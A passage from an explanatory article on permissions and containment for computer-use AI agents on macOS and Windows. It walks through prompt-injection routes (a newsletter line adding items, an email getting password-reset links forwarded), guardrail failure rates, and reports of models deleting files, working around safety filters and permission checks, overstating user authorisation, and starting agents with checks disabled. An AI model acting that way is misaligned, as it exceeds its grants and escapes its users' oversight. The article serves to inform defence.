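| Recorded macro | Whoever recorded it | Only where its author allowed for that | Normally nowhere | Often not |
| Computer-use agent | The model | Yes, anything it reads might | Usually to a company's server | Sometimes |

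Of the other three, the macro is most like an agent, since both can work through a long task while the user is away. Some macros also react to the screen, for example by clicking a button when a certain picture appears. But outside content can only trigger steps that the macro's author included, so the user can test a macro before relying on it.

Testing an agent is less useful for predicting its next run than testing conventional software. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, describe how OpenClaw and similar agents use skills, which are written instructions that add an ability. The model decides at each step which tools to use, so the same skill can lead to different actions depending on the model, the task and whatever else the agent has read. Safety rules written into an agent's instructions are also unreliable, because later text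 can override them.

Sending the screen to a server also affects people who never installed the agent. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search, summarise and send Apple Messages on a Mac (Sataua, 2026, *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*). Encryption protects a message on its way to the Mac but not after it arrives, and the sender isn't told that the recipient's agent can read it. Paul Walsh, a security expert, compared the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thought that too strong, because the feature is off until the user turns it on. His defence is fair as far as the user is concerned, but it doesn't cover her friends, who never chose to turn the feature on.

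OpenAI told Sataua that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them, and that conversations stay on the user's computer by default. The second claim is about where messages are stored, and a model running on a server still has to receive a message before it can summarise it.

### How text in one app leads to an action in another

macOS keeps Mail and Reminders apart, with separate memory and separate files. An agent brings their contents back together. Its software keeps a list that starts with its standing instructions and the user's request. After each action, it adds the result, such as the text of an email, and sends the whole list to the model. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents, including one designed mainly for security, and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way.

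Prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in text it was only meant to read, can start in one app and end in another. Suppose a user asks her agent to put the school bake sale in her calendar, and the details are in a newsletter in Mail. As a joke, a parent has added a line to the newsletter asking AI assistants to put 40 bananas on the reader's shopping list. If the agent follows that line, it will open her shopping list app and add the bananas.

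```
APP         WHAT THE AGENT DOES                        WHERE THE IDEA CAME FROM
Mail        opens the newsletter and reads it all      the user's request
Calendar    adds "Bake sale, Friday, 3 p.m."           the user's request
Reminders   adds "40 bananas" to the shopping list     the line in the newsletter
```

When the agent has full Accessibility access, neither macOS nor Reminders blocks the last step. The model is the only part of the system that made a mistake. The parent who wrote the line has no access to the user's Mac but has still changed something on it.

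A malicious parent could have told the agent to forward the user's latest bank statement. Checking each step separately might not catch this. Zhu and Wang point out that an agent with permission to read a confidential document and to send messages can leak the document by reading it and then sending its contents.

### How often agents cause damage by accident

Several tests from 2026 measured failure rates with and without an added safeguard. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) measured accidents on ordinary tasks. OpenAI ran its own computer-use safety evaluation, and Tenten, a developer site, reports the results. Anthropic measured prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6, and SuperAlign reproduces those figures.

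| Test and model | What counts as a failure | Without the safeguard | With it |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| OSGuard: Claude Sonnet 4.5, 45 tasks | The agent finishes the task but breaks a safety condition | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol | Unintended behaviour | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Unintended behaviour | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6, 200 attempts | At least one injection works | 78.6% | 57.1% |

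The tests differ too much for a comparison between companies.

For OSGuard, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan took 40 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, could already complete in ordinary desktop applications. They kept the instructions but changed what was on the computer, creating 45 riskier tasks that could still be completed safely. In one, which involves no attacker or harmful request, the user asks the agent to clear her YouTube history. The browser now also contains history from other sites, and the agent fails the safety check if it deletes that too.

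The agent finished all 45 tasks but broke at least one safety condition in 17 of them. It did worst where it could overwrite or delete something. With so few tasks, the true rate of unsafe runs for this kind of work could be from about 25% to 52%. The rate in everyday use is probably lower, because Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan often made the unsafe way to do a task the easier one.

They then added a second model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, as a guardrail. It received a screenshot and the accessibility tree, and checked each action before the agent carried it out. If the guardrail rejected an action, the agent could revise it twice before the run ended. Unsafe completions fell only from 17 to 15. The guardrail made one unsafe run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it.

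This guardrail had looked much better when it judged single actions, correctly sorting 79.9% of 324 actions into allowed, unrelated and unsafe. But on the 58 actions from the riskier tasks, it was right only half the time. Since 31 of those 58 were allowed, a guardrail that approved everything would have scored 53%. Another guardrail, DeAction, had reached 84% accuracy on the benchmark its developers published with it. On OSGuard, it caught only 21% of the unsafe actions.

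OpenAI's results are more encouraging, mainly because of the newer model. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, did better on its own than GPT-5.6 Sol did with OpenAI's Auto-Review safeguard. Auto-Review removed about four fifths of Sol's failures but only a quarter of Astra's. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists unauthorised transactions, data loss and excessive access among the behaviours that became rarer in its tests of browsing and office work.

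Sol also failed outside the laboratory. In July 2026, users of Codex reported that it had deleted their files without asking, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI gives warning about potentially disastrous ChatGPT behaviour* (2026). The problem appeared after Sol became the model behind Codex. One investor said the agent had deleted almost everything on his Mac. OpenAI called the problem "an honest mistake" and said it was most common when users gave the agent control of the computer with protections turned off. Codex can delete files with typed commands, so these accidents may not have involved the accessibility permission.

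They do show a weakness in that permission. The approval covers the app, whichever model the company runs in it. If a user had approved Codex before Sol arrived, a different model would have operated her computer afterwards, and the change would not have prompted macOS to ask her again.

### How often prompt injection works

With the safeguards off, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface. If every attempt had that chance independently of the others, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 20 attempts:

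```
1 − (1 − 0.178)^20 ≈ 0.98
```

The measured rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, so the attempts can't have been independent. Some scenarios must have been easy to attack, while about a fifth withstood all 200 attempts. The two percentages in the table equal 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios. In that case, Anthropic's safeguards protected three more scenarios.

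The one-attempt rate matters most when an attacker sends the same email to thousands of people, because it gives the share of their agents that would obey it. The 200-attempt rate matters more when an attacker targets one person and can keep emailing them.

How often attacks succeed also depends on the type of work. SuperAlign reports that when Opus 4.6 had a limited coding job and only terminal tools, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded, even with the safeguards off. A user therefore can't judge the risk of screen control from how well a model resists attacks as a programming assistant.

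Newer models resist injection better. *Agent Red Teaming*, a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, covers 19 scenarios and isn't limited to agents that operate a screen. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 4.8% of cases after 100 attempts, the best result among 14 models. The worst was a Gemini model, at 75.6%. The Gemini models tested predate Google's Mac feature of November 2026, so that figure may not apply to the model that now operates Macs. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5 set a new record for resistance on a Gray Swan benchmark, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" than Sol.

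If only one attack in a thousand works, an agent that reads a few dozen emails a day will rarely meet a successful one, but a single success still lets the attacker use everything the permission covers.

### Three causes of harm

OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, written for an early computer-use agent, identified risks from prompt injection, mistakes that are hard to reverse, and harmful requests from users. A permission can do little about harmful requests, because the user who makes them also grants the permission. It can do more about an agent that pursues a goal the user didn't set. It should therefore limit the harm from such goals, as well as from prompt injection and the agent's mistakes.

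With a narrower grant, the agent reads fewer apps, so less hostile text reaches it, and it has fewer apps to misuse if an injection works. In the bake sale example, a grant that covered only Mail and Calendar would have kept the bananas off the shopping list, but it wouldn't have stopped the agent from forwarding the bank statement, because that needs only Mail. Mail and the browser are the hardest apps to deal with because strangers can put text into both and an agent can use them to send data out.

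A narrower grant helps against mistakes only when the damage would be in an app that the task doesn't need. An agent limited to a spreadsheet can't delete photographs by accident, but it can still overwrite the wrong column. Many of the failures that OSGuard tests for also happen inside an app that the task needs. For example, an agent that deletes too much browser history needs the browser for its task, so a per-app grant would have to include it. Guarding against such mistakes takes a limit on the action, a backup, or a better model.

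The evidence on agents with goals of their own is less direct, because most of it concerns agents that pursue the user's goal by forbidden means. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish a task, and sometimes overstated what the user had authorised. In fewer than 0.01% of cases, the model started further agents with their permission checks turned off. In ExploitGym, OpenAI set a trap to test whether a model would cross a boundary. According to Tenten, GPT-5.6 Sol crossed it in 48.2% of cases and GPT-6 Astra never did.

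An operating-system limit is useful because it works whatever the agent's reasons are. If macOS blocks the agent from controlling Mail, the agent can't remove the block by claiming that the user agreed. But an agent trying to get past a limit will look for another route, which an agent that has made a mistake normally won't do. A grant that excludes Mail but includes Terminal could prevent many accidents, but an agent determined to send an email could still do so through Terminal.

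### Apple's warning of October 2026

On 2 October 2026, Apple warned developers about the risks of AI agents. The warning and the main complaint behind it concerned Full Disk Access, not Accessibility. Apple named no companies but promised to require "very explicit user action" before an app could get such broad access. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, had accused Meta's agent Muse of reading his private messages, although he said he had never turned on Full Disk Access. According to Reuters' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* (2026), Meta replied that Muse can't read messages unless the user turns on both Full Disk Access and a Messages connector. OpenAI's Messages plugin for ChatGPT also needed Full Disk Access, along with Accessibility and AppleScript. A week before the warning, OpenAI fixed a separate flaw in the ChatGPT Mac app. *Une faille de ChatGPT sur Mac exposait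 vos conversations et vos sessions* (Loupia, 2026) reported that malware already on the Mac could have used the flaw to take over the app, read past conversations and exploit browser sessions. In *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, Gruber (2026) suspects that many people approve every request because they expect a Mac to protect them as an iPhone does. On an iPhone, no permission lets another company's app read the user's iMessage conversations.

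### Are agents worse than the scripts people already run?

Mac users were giving risky software broad access long before AI agents arrived. For example, a script copied from a forum can use any Full Disk Access the user has given Terminal. The script may be unsigned and untested on a computer like hers, and a mistake in a folder name could make it delete the wrong folder. Similarly, a recorded macro that clicks "Save" at a fixed position will click "Delete" if the app's developer swaps the two buttons.

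A capable agent could read the new label and stop. It might also refuse an obviously harmful request, or ask the user before deleting anything. For someone who can't read code, an agent with strong defences may well be safer than a script from a stranger.

The script's one advantage is that it stays the same. An expert can read it before it runs, and text in a newsletter can't add a step to it unless the script was written to take instructions from email. An agent's failures are harder to predict, and they accumulate with use. If everyday tasks were as risky as those in OpenAI's test, which is unlikely, a person who gave GPT-6 Astra ten tasks a day would see unintended behaviour about once every four days.

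People who choose an agent may still run strangers' code, because skills for OpenClaw-style agents can come with their own programs. Pirch and colleagues note that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious third-party skills in February 2026. A user who installs a skill with its own program takes on the risk of a script she hasn't read, in addition to the risk that hostile text will mislead the agent.

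The comparison with scripts is a reasonable argument for letting people use agents, but a poor one for giving an agent access to every app, because Terminal's broad access is what makes a bad script so dangerous.

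## Can macOS limit an agent to chosen apps?

Starting with version 27.3, macOS will let a user choose which apps an agent may control. Apple introduced the choice on 16 November 2026, in the second beta (test version), and a third beta was out by 3 December. The final version had not appeared by 6 December, and Neto (2026), in *Sabe quantos emails e mensagens expõe ao dar acesso a uma app*, warns that details may still change. The limit applies to whole apps, so it protects the user much more if the agent can control only Notes, where it can't do much harm, than if it can control only Terminal, through which it can do almost anything.

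### One setting becomes two

Up to macOS 27.2, screen readers, window managers and AI agents all relied on one setting, "Device Control and Data Access". Apple has split it in two:

- **Accessibility** is for assistive technology. The user allows the app or refuses it, and an app she allows can still operate everything.
- **System & App Protection Override** is for other software that controls apps, including AI agents. The user can choose the apps it may control or give it the whole Mac.

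A user could let an agent control Mail but not Messages, according to a 9to5Mac report that Hackett quotes. The name "System & App Protection Override" fits only that setting's broadest option. An agent that can control only Notes still appears under it, which sounds as if the agent had switched off the Mac's defences.

Makers of assistive technology can ask Apple for an entitlement that gives new users the same experience as before macOS 27.3. Apple offers makers of disk-backup software a similar entitlement for Full Disk Access. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that apps Apple already knows keep their old behaviour for now, even without an entitlement, and that Apple will publish more details later. Tsai couldn't tell whether the backup entitlement only skips some of the warnings or also unlocks functions that other apps no longer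 have.

Permissions that users granted before the update stay in force, so an agent they have already approved can still control every app. Apple says that to limit that agent, the user has to remove it from the list in System Settings, add it again and choose specific apps.

### Adding an agent

Suppose the woman with the expense claim installs a new agent on macOS 27.3 to upload her receipt. She would set it up roughly like this:

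1. In System Settings, she opens Privacy & Security and then System & App Protection Override.
2. She clicks the plus button and selects the agent.
3. In the dialog that appears, she clicks Choose Apps.
4. She selects Photos and her browser.
5. Next to each one, she chooses Ask First or At Any Time.

With Ask First, the agent needs her permission before it controls that app. Her answer applies to the whole app, so if she lets the agent into Photos to find the receipt, it can also delete pictures there. Apple's notice to developers describes this as asking "every time they require access", but doesn't specify whether one answer lasts for a click, a task or a whole day.

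She can also give the agent access to the whole Mac from the same dialog. Apple calls the button "Bypass System Protections", though Tsai saw "Override System Protections" in the second beta. She then has to confirm five powers separately, click another button and enter her password. Heer (2026), in *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS*, compares the similar dialog for Full Disk Access to initialling every paragraph of a legal document. Choosing two apps is less work than completing these steps, which should steer some people towards granting narrower access.

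While the agent controls another app, macOS shows a blue indicator in the menu bar. It shows that the agent is active but not what it is doing. Pogorelec reports that early testers on Reddit complained that they couldn't dismiss it. One was annoyed to see it for window managers he had already approved, so the indicator seems to cover permissions granted earlier too. If so, it is the only part of the change that helps people who never revisit their settings.

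A day after the second beta came out, 9to5Mac published a Terminal command that hides the indicator. This is convenient for someone who runs a window manager all day. But an agent that can type in Terminal may be able to run it too, and the user would then lose the only visible sign that the agent was working.

### What Apple hasn't explained

To enforce a per-app grant, macOS has to check both whether the user approved the agent and which app the agent is trying to control. The second check is fairly simple when the agent presses a button through the accessibility API, because the call identifies the app that owns the button.

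A synthetic click is harder to check because it may specify only a point on the screen. Suppose an agent limited to Notes is about to click a point in the Notes window when a chat window opens over it. To enforce the limit, macOS has to detect that the click would now land in the chat app and block it. Synthetic key presses raise the same problem. Apple promises in its support article that an app can access "only what you choose", but the article doesn't describe how macOS handles these cases.

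| What an agent limited to Notes tries to do | What Apple's support article says |
| :- | :- |
| Press a button in Notes | The agent can do it |
| Press a button in Mail | The agent can't do it |
| Click where another app's window has just opened | No specific rule |
| Pick a file in the Open dialog that Notes displays | No specific rule |
| Capture the whole screen | No specific rule |
| Record what the user types in Mail | No specific rule |

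Notes can attach files through the Open dialog. If control of Notes includes that dialog, the agent could attach a tax return from the Documents folder to a note and read it there, even though the user didn't give the agent access to the folder.

Apple doesn't explain which windows an app with a per-app grant can see, which is the most important omission for agents that work from screenshots. It says only that an app with the full override can see every window, including background windows. Apple also promises that protections stay in place for the rest of the user's data, which suggests that a per-app grant doesn't expose other windows.

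But macOS has a separate permission for screen recording, and Apple has announced no per-app limit for it. An agent that already has that permission can presumably still capture the whole display. Suppose a user limits such an agent to Notes while an email is open beside the Notes window. The agent could read the email in a screenshot, follow a malicious instruction in it and delete her notes. She should therefore also check the Screen & System Audio Recording list, and remove the agent from it if the agent can work without screenshots or can use the window picker instead.

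### Six apps under a narrow grant

The woman filing the expense claim has six apps open: Mail, a browser, Photos, a password manager, Terminal and System Settings. If she limits the agent to Photos and the browser, it can't use the other four, but it can still reach all her pictures and online accounts.

This is a considerable improvement, because the four apps include Terminal and System Settings, which could have given the agent access to nearly everything else. But the two remaining apps still allow a serious leak. A web page could trick the agent into finding the picture of her passport in Photos and uploading it through the browser. She could prevent this by exporting the receipt herself and giving the agent only the browser, but then she would be doing part of the agent's job.

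The difference between apps is clearest when the agent can control only one. Suppose she also uses Notes, which makes seven:

| The one app on the agent's list | What the agent can do in it | What else it may reach |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Notes | Read, change and delete her notes | People she shares notes with |
| Mail | Read ten years of messages and send new ones as her | Accounts that send password-reset links by email |
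| Browser | Act as her on twelve sites | Webmail, files in cloud storage, and her bank |
| Terminal | Run commands | Most of her files, her employer's server, and any app Terminal can control |

**Notes.** Most of the damage would stay inside the app. If one of her notes contains her login password, the agent can read it but can't open System Settings to use it. Keeping the password there is still a bad idea, because the agent would send it to its model with the rest of the note. Shared notes are the main way for malicious instructions to get in and private text to get out. Someone else could add an instruction to a shared shopping list, and the agent could copy a private note into that list, where the other person could read it.

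An agent limited to Mail can't open an online shop, but it could still help a thief take over the user's account there. The thief first sends the user an email with a hidden instruction telling the agent to forward him any password reset links. He then asks the shop to reset the user's password, and the shop emails the user a link. If the agent forwards it, the thief can set a new password and log in. A per-app limit would not stop this, because the agent never leaves Mail.

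Her employer's website and her bank both open in her browser, and macOS 27.3 has no setting that lets the agent use one but not the other. Leaving Mail off the list doesn't protect her email if she is also signed in to webmail. If her password manager has a browser extension, the agent may be able to use it to fill in passwords while the vault is unlocked, even though the password manager isn't on the list.

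She could install a second browser, sign in only to her employer's website there, and put that browser on the agent's list. The per-app grant would then amount to a grant for one website. She would need the discipline to keep her other accounts out of that browser, because checking her bank balance there even once would remove the protection. The separate browser also doesn't stop the agent from visiting other public websites and sending them whatever it has read.

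A grant for Terminal limits the agent very little. Terminal has Full Disk Access on her Mac, so the agent can read her stored email and photographs without opening Mail or Photos. If she once gave Terminal the old Accessibility permission so that a script could click buttons, that permission remains after the update, and the agent could type a command that operates Mail even though Mail isn't on its list.

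macOS 27 has added some protection against commands like these. Apple's release notes, quoted in *What just changed in XProtect?* (2026), explain that macOS now denies access to files in other developers' app containers by default, where it used to ask the user. It can also block access to other app data that malware often targets. The user can change both in Privacy & Security. They probably don't help this woman, because Apple describes Full Disk Access as access to all the files on the Mac. She would have to take that permission away from Terminal first, and some of her own commands might then stop working.

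System Settings would also be a poor choice, because an agent that can control it could add Mail and Terminal to its own list if macOS doesn't require a password for that change. Apple mentions a password for turning on the full override, but its instructions for changing an app's list of chosen apps are only to click an Info button, make the changes and click Done.

### Private Folders

Apple has also made Full Disk Access narrower. The second beta let users give an app access to particular protected folders instead of the whole disk. In early December, reports on the third beta called this feature Private Folders. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) presents it as a compromise for apps that need some sensitive data but not everything.

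When an app asks for the folder where Mail or Messages keeps its data, the prompt in the third beta shows how many emails or messages are in it. The prompt also gives the date of the oldest and warns that the app will be able to read future messages, according to Neto. An app given access to the folder can read, change, delete and export everything in it. Network drives and removable disks have their own prompts.

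Users can judge a number more easily than a general warning about "your data". A user who thinks she is sharing this week's email may hesitate if she learns that the folder holds 60,000 messages going back to 2016. AppleInsider's *macOS Private Folders tells you how much you risk* (2026) also presents the count as a measure of what a user could expose to an AI service.

For an agent that works with email, access to the folder and control of the Mail app overlap:

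| | Access to Mail's folder | Control of the Mail app |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Read old messages | Yes, in bulk | Yes, but usually more slowly |
| Delete messages | Yes | Yes |
| Send email as the user | No | Yes |
| Number of messages shown in the prompt | Yes, in the third beta | Not in the reports so far |

An agent that only summarises the user's email could read Mail's message folder instead of using the app, which would leave it no way to send anything from the user's account. But it could copy ten years of messages in moments, while an agent working through Mail's windows would have to open them one by one or search for them. Refusing access to the folder also adds little privacy if the user then lets the agent use Mail, because it can read the same messages on the screen.

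Neither route offers read-only access. Tsai wants a read-only option for folders because he would be more comfortable sharing data with an app that can't damage it. As a developer, he also doesn't want to request more access than his app needs. The same option for app control would suit an agent that only needs to read a calendar.

### Reactions from developers and Mac writers

Most of the praise concerns Full Disk Access. In October, Gruber worried that Apple might not let experienced users accept a frightening warning and keep their Macs as open as before. After seeing the second beta, he wrote in a comment that Tsai quotes that the changes give users "more, not less, control over their Macs". He also praised the "very considered design" in a post about Apple's support article, which covers the override too.

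In *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, Viticci (2026) was relieved for a similar reason. Experienced users can still click through the warnings and give Codex or Claude access to the whole disk, while everyone else can share only certain folders. He thinks this could make agents more popular, because people who don't trust Meta or OpenAI with everything could still use their apps. But those companies would have to make their agents work with partial access.

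Viticci also has some sympathy for the complaint that the warnings benefit Apple, since its own Siri AI has comparable access without asking for it in the same way. Heer doubts that most people will choose an agent that triggers such warnings when the built-in assistant doesn't. He also worries that the warnings will become less effective if they appear for ordinary utilities such as Unclack, a small app that has to monitor the keyboard so it can mute the microphone while the user types.

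These writers mostly discuss the dialogs and what users will think of them. Neither Viticci nor Heer reports testing whether macOS stops an agent from operating an app that isn't on its list. Their approval is therefore good evidence that Apple has kept a way to grant full access, but not that the limited grant works.

Tsai found the new settings confusing to use. Apple had promised a single method for users to select the requesting app from a list, but the page he opened had no list, only a plus button. He had also hoped that an app could ask for all its permissions in one dialog, but it still can't. Until now, an app could trigger an alert that took the user to the right setting, but he presumes that users will have to add apps to the new setting by hand.

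Tsai's most serious criticism is that an app with only partial access has no API for telling macOS which folders it needs or finding out which ones it has. He is writing about Full Disk Access, but the list of chosen apps seems to have the same problem, because Apple tells users to check the app's setup instructions or contact its developer if they don't know what to select. The older function that agents call to check their Accessibility permission returns only true or false, so an agent can't use it to learn that it has access to Notes but not Mail.

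An agent might therefore discover a missing permission only when it fails halfway through a task. It could have read the receipt and filled in the form before finding that it can't open Photos to get the picture. Kevin Grant, whom Tsai quotes, doubts that developers will handle every combination of permissions. With six apps, each of which can be off the list, on Ask First or on At Any Time, there are already hundreds:

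```
3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 729
```

A developer wouldn't have to test all of them separately, but the agent would still need to respond sensibly whenever an app is unavailable. An API that let the agent request Photos and the browser by name would spare the user some guesswork and make the narrow grant easier to choose. A developer could also use it to request all six apps, even if the agent didn't need them all, so macOS would still have to leave the decision to the user.

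Tsai also doubts whether the permissions work reliably. His customers still report that apps ask for Automation access but don't appear in the settings, or that apps they add to Full Disk Access don't show up. Sometimes users have to reset the permissions with a Terminal command and then grant them again. More detailed permissions will make this more tedious, because users will also have to remember which apps they chose.

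Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, wanted fewer alerts so that agents could work on a Mac "without constant babysitting". In a post quoted by Tsai, he complained that Apple had responded with new, scarier ones. At Any Time should address part of his complaint, because it lets the agent control the chosen apps without asking each time. But someone still has to click through the setup on each new Mac, and the agent's other permissions can trigger their own prompts.

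Steinberger was trying to build iPhone apps on a Mac with, in his words, "no data to protect", and he couldn't leave the agent to work unattended. Apple's warnings about email, photographs and bank accounts make little sense on a machine like that, because an agent can't leak personal messages that were never stored there. The machine may still hold something valuable, such as the keys a developer uses to sign apps.

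## Does a separate account or desktop contain an agent?

An agent can have full control of a computer without much risk if the computer holds nothing the user cares about, as with Steinberger's Mac, which had "no data to protect". Few people keep a spare computer for this, but an operating system can provide similar separation on one machine by giving the agent its own user account and desktop. Microsoft has been building this into Windows since October 2025. The separation protects whatever the user keeps out of the agent's space, but most useful tasks require her to put some of her files and accounts there.

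### An account for the agent

Windows already separates people who share a computer. Each person has an account, and every file has an access control list of the accounts that may read or change it. If a woman shares a PC with her son, programs he starts can't open her documents unless she lets them, but any program she starts, normally including an agent, can open them all.

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) announced accounts for agents. The first agent to use one was Copilot Actions, which clicks, types and scrolls in a user's apps. The agent and the apps it opens run under a standard account, which has no administrator rights. They run in an agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop, so the agent and the user can work at the same time. The user can watch the agent's progress and take over at any time. She gives it access to a folder by sharing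 the folder with its account, as she would with another person.

The Windows feature is off by default. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), only an administrator can turn it on, and this turns it on for everyone who uses the computer. Windows treats the agent as another user, so someone who tries to shut down during a Copilot Actions conversation may see the warning "Someone else is still using this PC."

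A separate account removes much of the authority an agent would have on the user's own desktop. The agent can open the same browser as the user, but its account normally can't read the part of the user's profile where the browser keeps cookies, so the agent shouldn't inherit any of the user's logins. It also can't press a button in the user's mail program, because that window is in a different session.

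### The six folders

An agent that can't open any of the user's files is of little use for office work, so Microsoft made an exception for six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, once the feature was on, an agent that needed files in these folders automatically got permission to read and change them. A user who objected had to turn the whole feature off.

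Those six folders hold nearly every file many people care about. Downloads is especially risky because people forget what is in it, such as old bank statements or recovery codes for an online account. One such file could give the agent back access that the separate browser had removed.

Microsoft changed the rule in test versions released by early December 2025. Windows now asks for consent when an agent requests access to files in the six folders, and each agent has its own settings page with the choices "Allow Always", "Ask every time" and "Never allow". A user can give one agent access and deny it to another, but each choice applies to all six folders, so she can't use this setting to share Pictures and withhold Documents. Whatever she chooses, the agent can still open folders that every account on the computer can open, and by default it can use any app available to all users.

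Microsoft also set a goal of having users approve "all queries for user data as well as actions taken". The "Allow Always" option doesn't meet that goal, and a user who has answered the same prompt ten times in a morning will probably choose it.

Both of Microsoft's pages warn that cross-prompt injection, the company's name for prompt injection through a document or an app's window, could lead to stolen data or installed malware. A separate account doesn't make the model better at resisting injected instructions. Files from strangers usually arrive in Downloads, one of the six shared folders, so an agent could read a malicious PDF there and then look for something worth stealing in Documents.

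### Process isolation and session isolation

In June 2026, Microsoft introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a set of tools for restricting an agent or the code it runs. A developer lists the files and network destinations that a task needs, and the operating system blocks the rest. In *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), Microsoft argues that an agent "cannot be its own security authority" and gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent may need to read the live server's settings, but it shouldn't change them. MXC is meant to block any change, even if the agent tries to make one as the fastest way to finish the task.

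To write a narrow policy, a developer has to know what a program uses. MXC has an audit mode that records this, but *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (Spcnet.it, 2026) warns that the mode effectively turns the sandbox off and is therefore safe only with trusted code.

MXC can isolate a process or a whole session:

| | Process isolation | Session isolation |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Where the program runs | In the user's own session | In another session, under another account |
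| What Windows separates | Files and network destinations outside the policy | The desktop, clipboard, input devices and windows as well |
| What it suits | Code that an agent writes and runs | Long tasks, and tasks that need a desktop |

Process isolation does little to restrict an agent's clicks. In Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, the example coding agent runs in the user's session, and only its tools and code run inside containers. According to the same page, Simular's agent Sai uses MXC to keep its shell commands inside an allowed workspace. A limit on shell commands doesn't apply to mouse clicks, and an ordinary Windows program needs no permission to click in the user's other apps.

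Moving the clicking software into the process container probably wouldn't work either. MXC's process isolation appears to build on Windows app containers, which Microsoft says run programs at a low integrity level. At that level, the agent couldn't send input to ordinary apps.

Session isolation suits computer-use agents better. If the user copies a password, it doesn't reach the agent's clipboard. If a chat window opens on her desktop while the agent is typing, the agent's text still goes to its own desktop. The agent can't draw a fake password prompt over her work. Because the agent has its own account, Windows can record whether she or the agent deleted a file.

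However, the first version supported only non-interactive sessions. On Windows, that term usually means a session with no visible desktop and no input from a person, so it suits background jobs better than an agent that a user wants to watch.

It is also unclear how well these barriers would withstand a determined attack. In 2025, Microsoft promised to defend the agent workspace as a security boundary, which means fixing ways through it as security flaws. But in August 2026, Microsoft's documentation for the MXC preview told developers not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary yet. Some policies allowed too much, and the Windows version couldn't yet filter network traffic by destination. MXC left preview in October, and the new version can block outgoing connections. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) advises developers to test the restrictions on the exact system they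 use, because support varies.

Google Project Zero found flaws in Administrator Protection, which also relies on a separate account within the same copy of Windows. Those flaws are a reason for caution about using a separate account to contain an agent.

Microsoft's features are at different stages:

| Feature | Status |
| :- | :- |
| Agent workspace | Experimental, for Windows testers, as of December 2025 |
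| MXC process isolation | Released on 7 October 2026, for Windows 11 24H2 and later |
| MXC session isolation | Experimental in August 2026, probably released in October |
| MXC micro-virtual machines | Experimental |
| Central management of process containers | Promised "soon" in October 2026 |
| Windows 365 for Agents (cloud desktops) | Released, with some features in preview |

The entry for session isolation is tentative. Spcnet.it and CodeReport Global both list the feature after the October release without clearly marking it as experimental, but neither confirms that it is ready for general use. Central management, reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026), would let a company set agents' limits on its employees' computers instead of relying on each agent's developer.

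### Virtual machines, cloud desktops and virtual displays

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. It usually separates an agent from the user's data more strongly than a second account does, because an attacker who gains full control of the agent's copy of Windows still has to break out of the virtual machine. Windows Sandbox, for example, runs untrusted programs in a lightweight virtual machine. By default it starts clean and deletes everything when it closes, so the user must install apps and sign in again each time.

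Microsoft used a separate session for the agent workspace because it is more efficient than Windows Sandbox for common operations. Microsoft is also developing micro-virtual machines, which use less memory and start faster than full virtual machines. It says it is doing this because research shows language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes.

A cloud desktop moves the agent off the user's computer. With Windows 365 for Agents, a company gives its agent a Cloud PC, a Windows desktop that runs in Microsoft's data centres. If an attacker takes over the agent, the company can delete the Cloud PC. But an agent that can reach the company's other systems can do more lasting damage, and customers want it to have that access. Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) explains that critical work often happens in applications that were built for people and contain sensitive data.

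In November 2026, Microsoft started a preview that lets agents on Cloud PCs use applications on a company's own servers. It also announced a private preview of Cloud PCs that persist between tasks. Both make the agents more useful but less isolated. Deleting a Cloud PC doesn't reverse a wrong payment that an agent made in the company's billing system. A Cloud PC that persists can also accumulate files, sign-ins and malicious text from earlier tasks.

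On Android, system software can run an app for an agent on a virtual display, a screen that exists only in the phone's memory. The user can read the news on her real screen while the agent orders dinner on the virtual one. If the agent can see and tap only the virtual display, it can't read or accidentally tap anything on the real one. But the agent is still using her installed copy of the delivery app, with her account and saved card, so the virtual display doesn't separate it from her accounts.

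| Where the agent works | What it can see | Are her signed-in sessions there? | Setup | What a mistake can reach |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Her own desktop | Every window she can see | Yes | Almost none | All her apps, files and accounts |
| Separate Windows session | Its own desktop, and folders she shares | Not until she signs in there | An administrator turns it on, and she signs in to what the task needs | Shared folders and any account she adds |
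| Virtual machine | The simulated computer | Not until she signs in there | Install apps and sign in, perhaps every time | The virtual machine, shared folders and added accounts |
| Cloud desktop | A computer in a data centre | Not until someone signs in there | A company has to buy and manage it | The Cloud PC and any company system it can use |
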